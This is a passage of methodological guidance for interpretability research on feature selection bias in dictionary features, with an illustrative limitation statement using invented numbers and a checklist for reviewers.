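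A preset threshold may offer little protection in early exploratory work. Lee required a candidate feature to fire on at least 5% of a label's statements. Setting that threshold in advance would not have made it more meaningful, because there were only 12 underdetermined statements and a feature could meet the threshold by firing on one of them.

Fixing thresholds matters most when researchers want to make a general or causal claim. While they are still looking for hypotheses, they can adjust the selection rule freely if they label the work as exploratory. They can then write down the final rule and apply it once to new prompts. If the threshold is arbitrary, they can also report the result at half and double its value. If 82% of the top 100 features are interpretable, 80% of the top 200 and 77% of the top 400, the exact threshold has little effect on the result.

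### Rewriting a vague limitation

Suppose a paper about the capital-city task reports that 80% of its features are interpretable and adds that "our features may not be representative." Using invented numbers, the researchers could replace that sentence with the following:

> We started with all 16,384 features in the layer-12 dictionary and dropped 6,384 that never fired in ten million tokens of web text. We ranked the remaining 10,000 live features by the size of their attribution to the answer on 71 capital-city prompts and kept the top 200. We removed no features by eye. The 200 features account for 70% of the total attribution at this layer. Raters who did not know which features we had picked judged 160 of the 200 (80%) interpretable, compared with 39 of 100 drawn at random from the other 9,800. We therefore estimate that 40% of live features are interpretable (95% interval 30 to 49%),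 so using our 80% for all live features would overstate the share by about 40 points. Interpretable features among the 200 carry 56% of the attribution. The total for all interpretable features lies between 56% and 86%, depending on which of the features we did not pick are interpretable. We had first ranked features by difference in activation, but abandoned that ranking after rating 20 features, of which 11 were interpretable. We studied no other task or layer.

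The last paragraph may be the hardest to write, because in it the researchers admit that they changed the rule after seeing a less attractive result. Readers also learn from it that the choice of rule probably raised the 80% figure, which they couldn't tell from the other numbers alone.

The full statement can go in an appendix, but the key comparison should appear wherever the headline figure does. In the abstract, one sentence is enough: "Of the 200 features with the highest attribution, 80% were interpretable, compared with about 40% of all live features."

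A team without control ratings can still say which way the bias probably runs and why. For example, it could explain that it rated no unpicked features and that 80% is probably too high for the dictionary, given Marks and colleagues' ratings. The comparison with those ratings is too narrow to show how much to correct the figure.

If the paper's main result is an effect size, the disclosure should instead include the effect of matched random features and whether the prompts were separate from those used to select the features.

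### A checklist for reviewers

A reviewer can ask these questions about any paper that explains a selected set of features. If there is time to request only one new result, the most useful is usually a rating of randomly drawn features for a claim about interpretability, or a measurement on fresh prompts for a claim about effect size.

1. Which features, prompts and tasks does the main claim cover, and does the abstract keep to them?
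2. Could another researcher reproduce the list of features from the stated rule, including how it breaks ties and what the researchers removed by eye?
3. How many features remained after each step, starting from the whole dictionary?
4. What share of the attribution, or of the model's behaviour, do the picked features account for?
5. Did the researchers measure effects on prompts that played no part in the selection?
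6. How did random or matched features score on the same measure?
7. Which other tasks, layers, scores and cut-offs did the researchers try, and when did they settle on the ones they report?
8. In which direction has the selection probably moved the main figure, and by how much?
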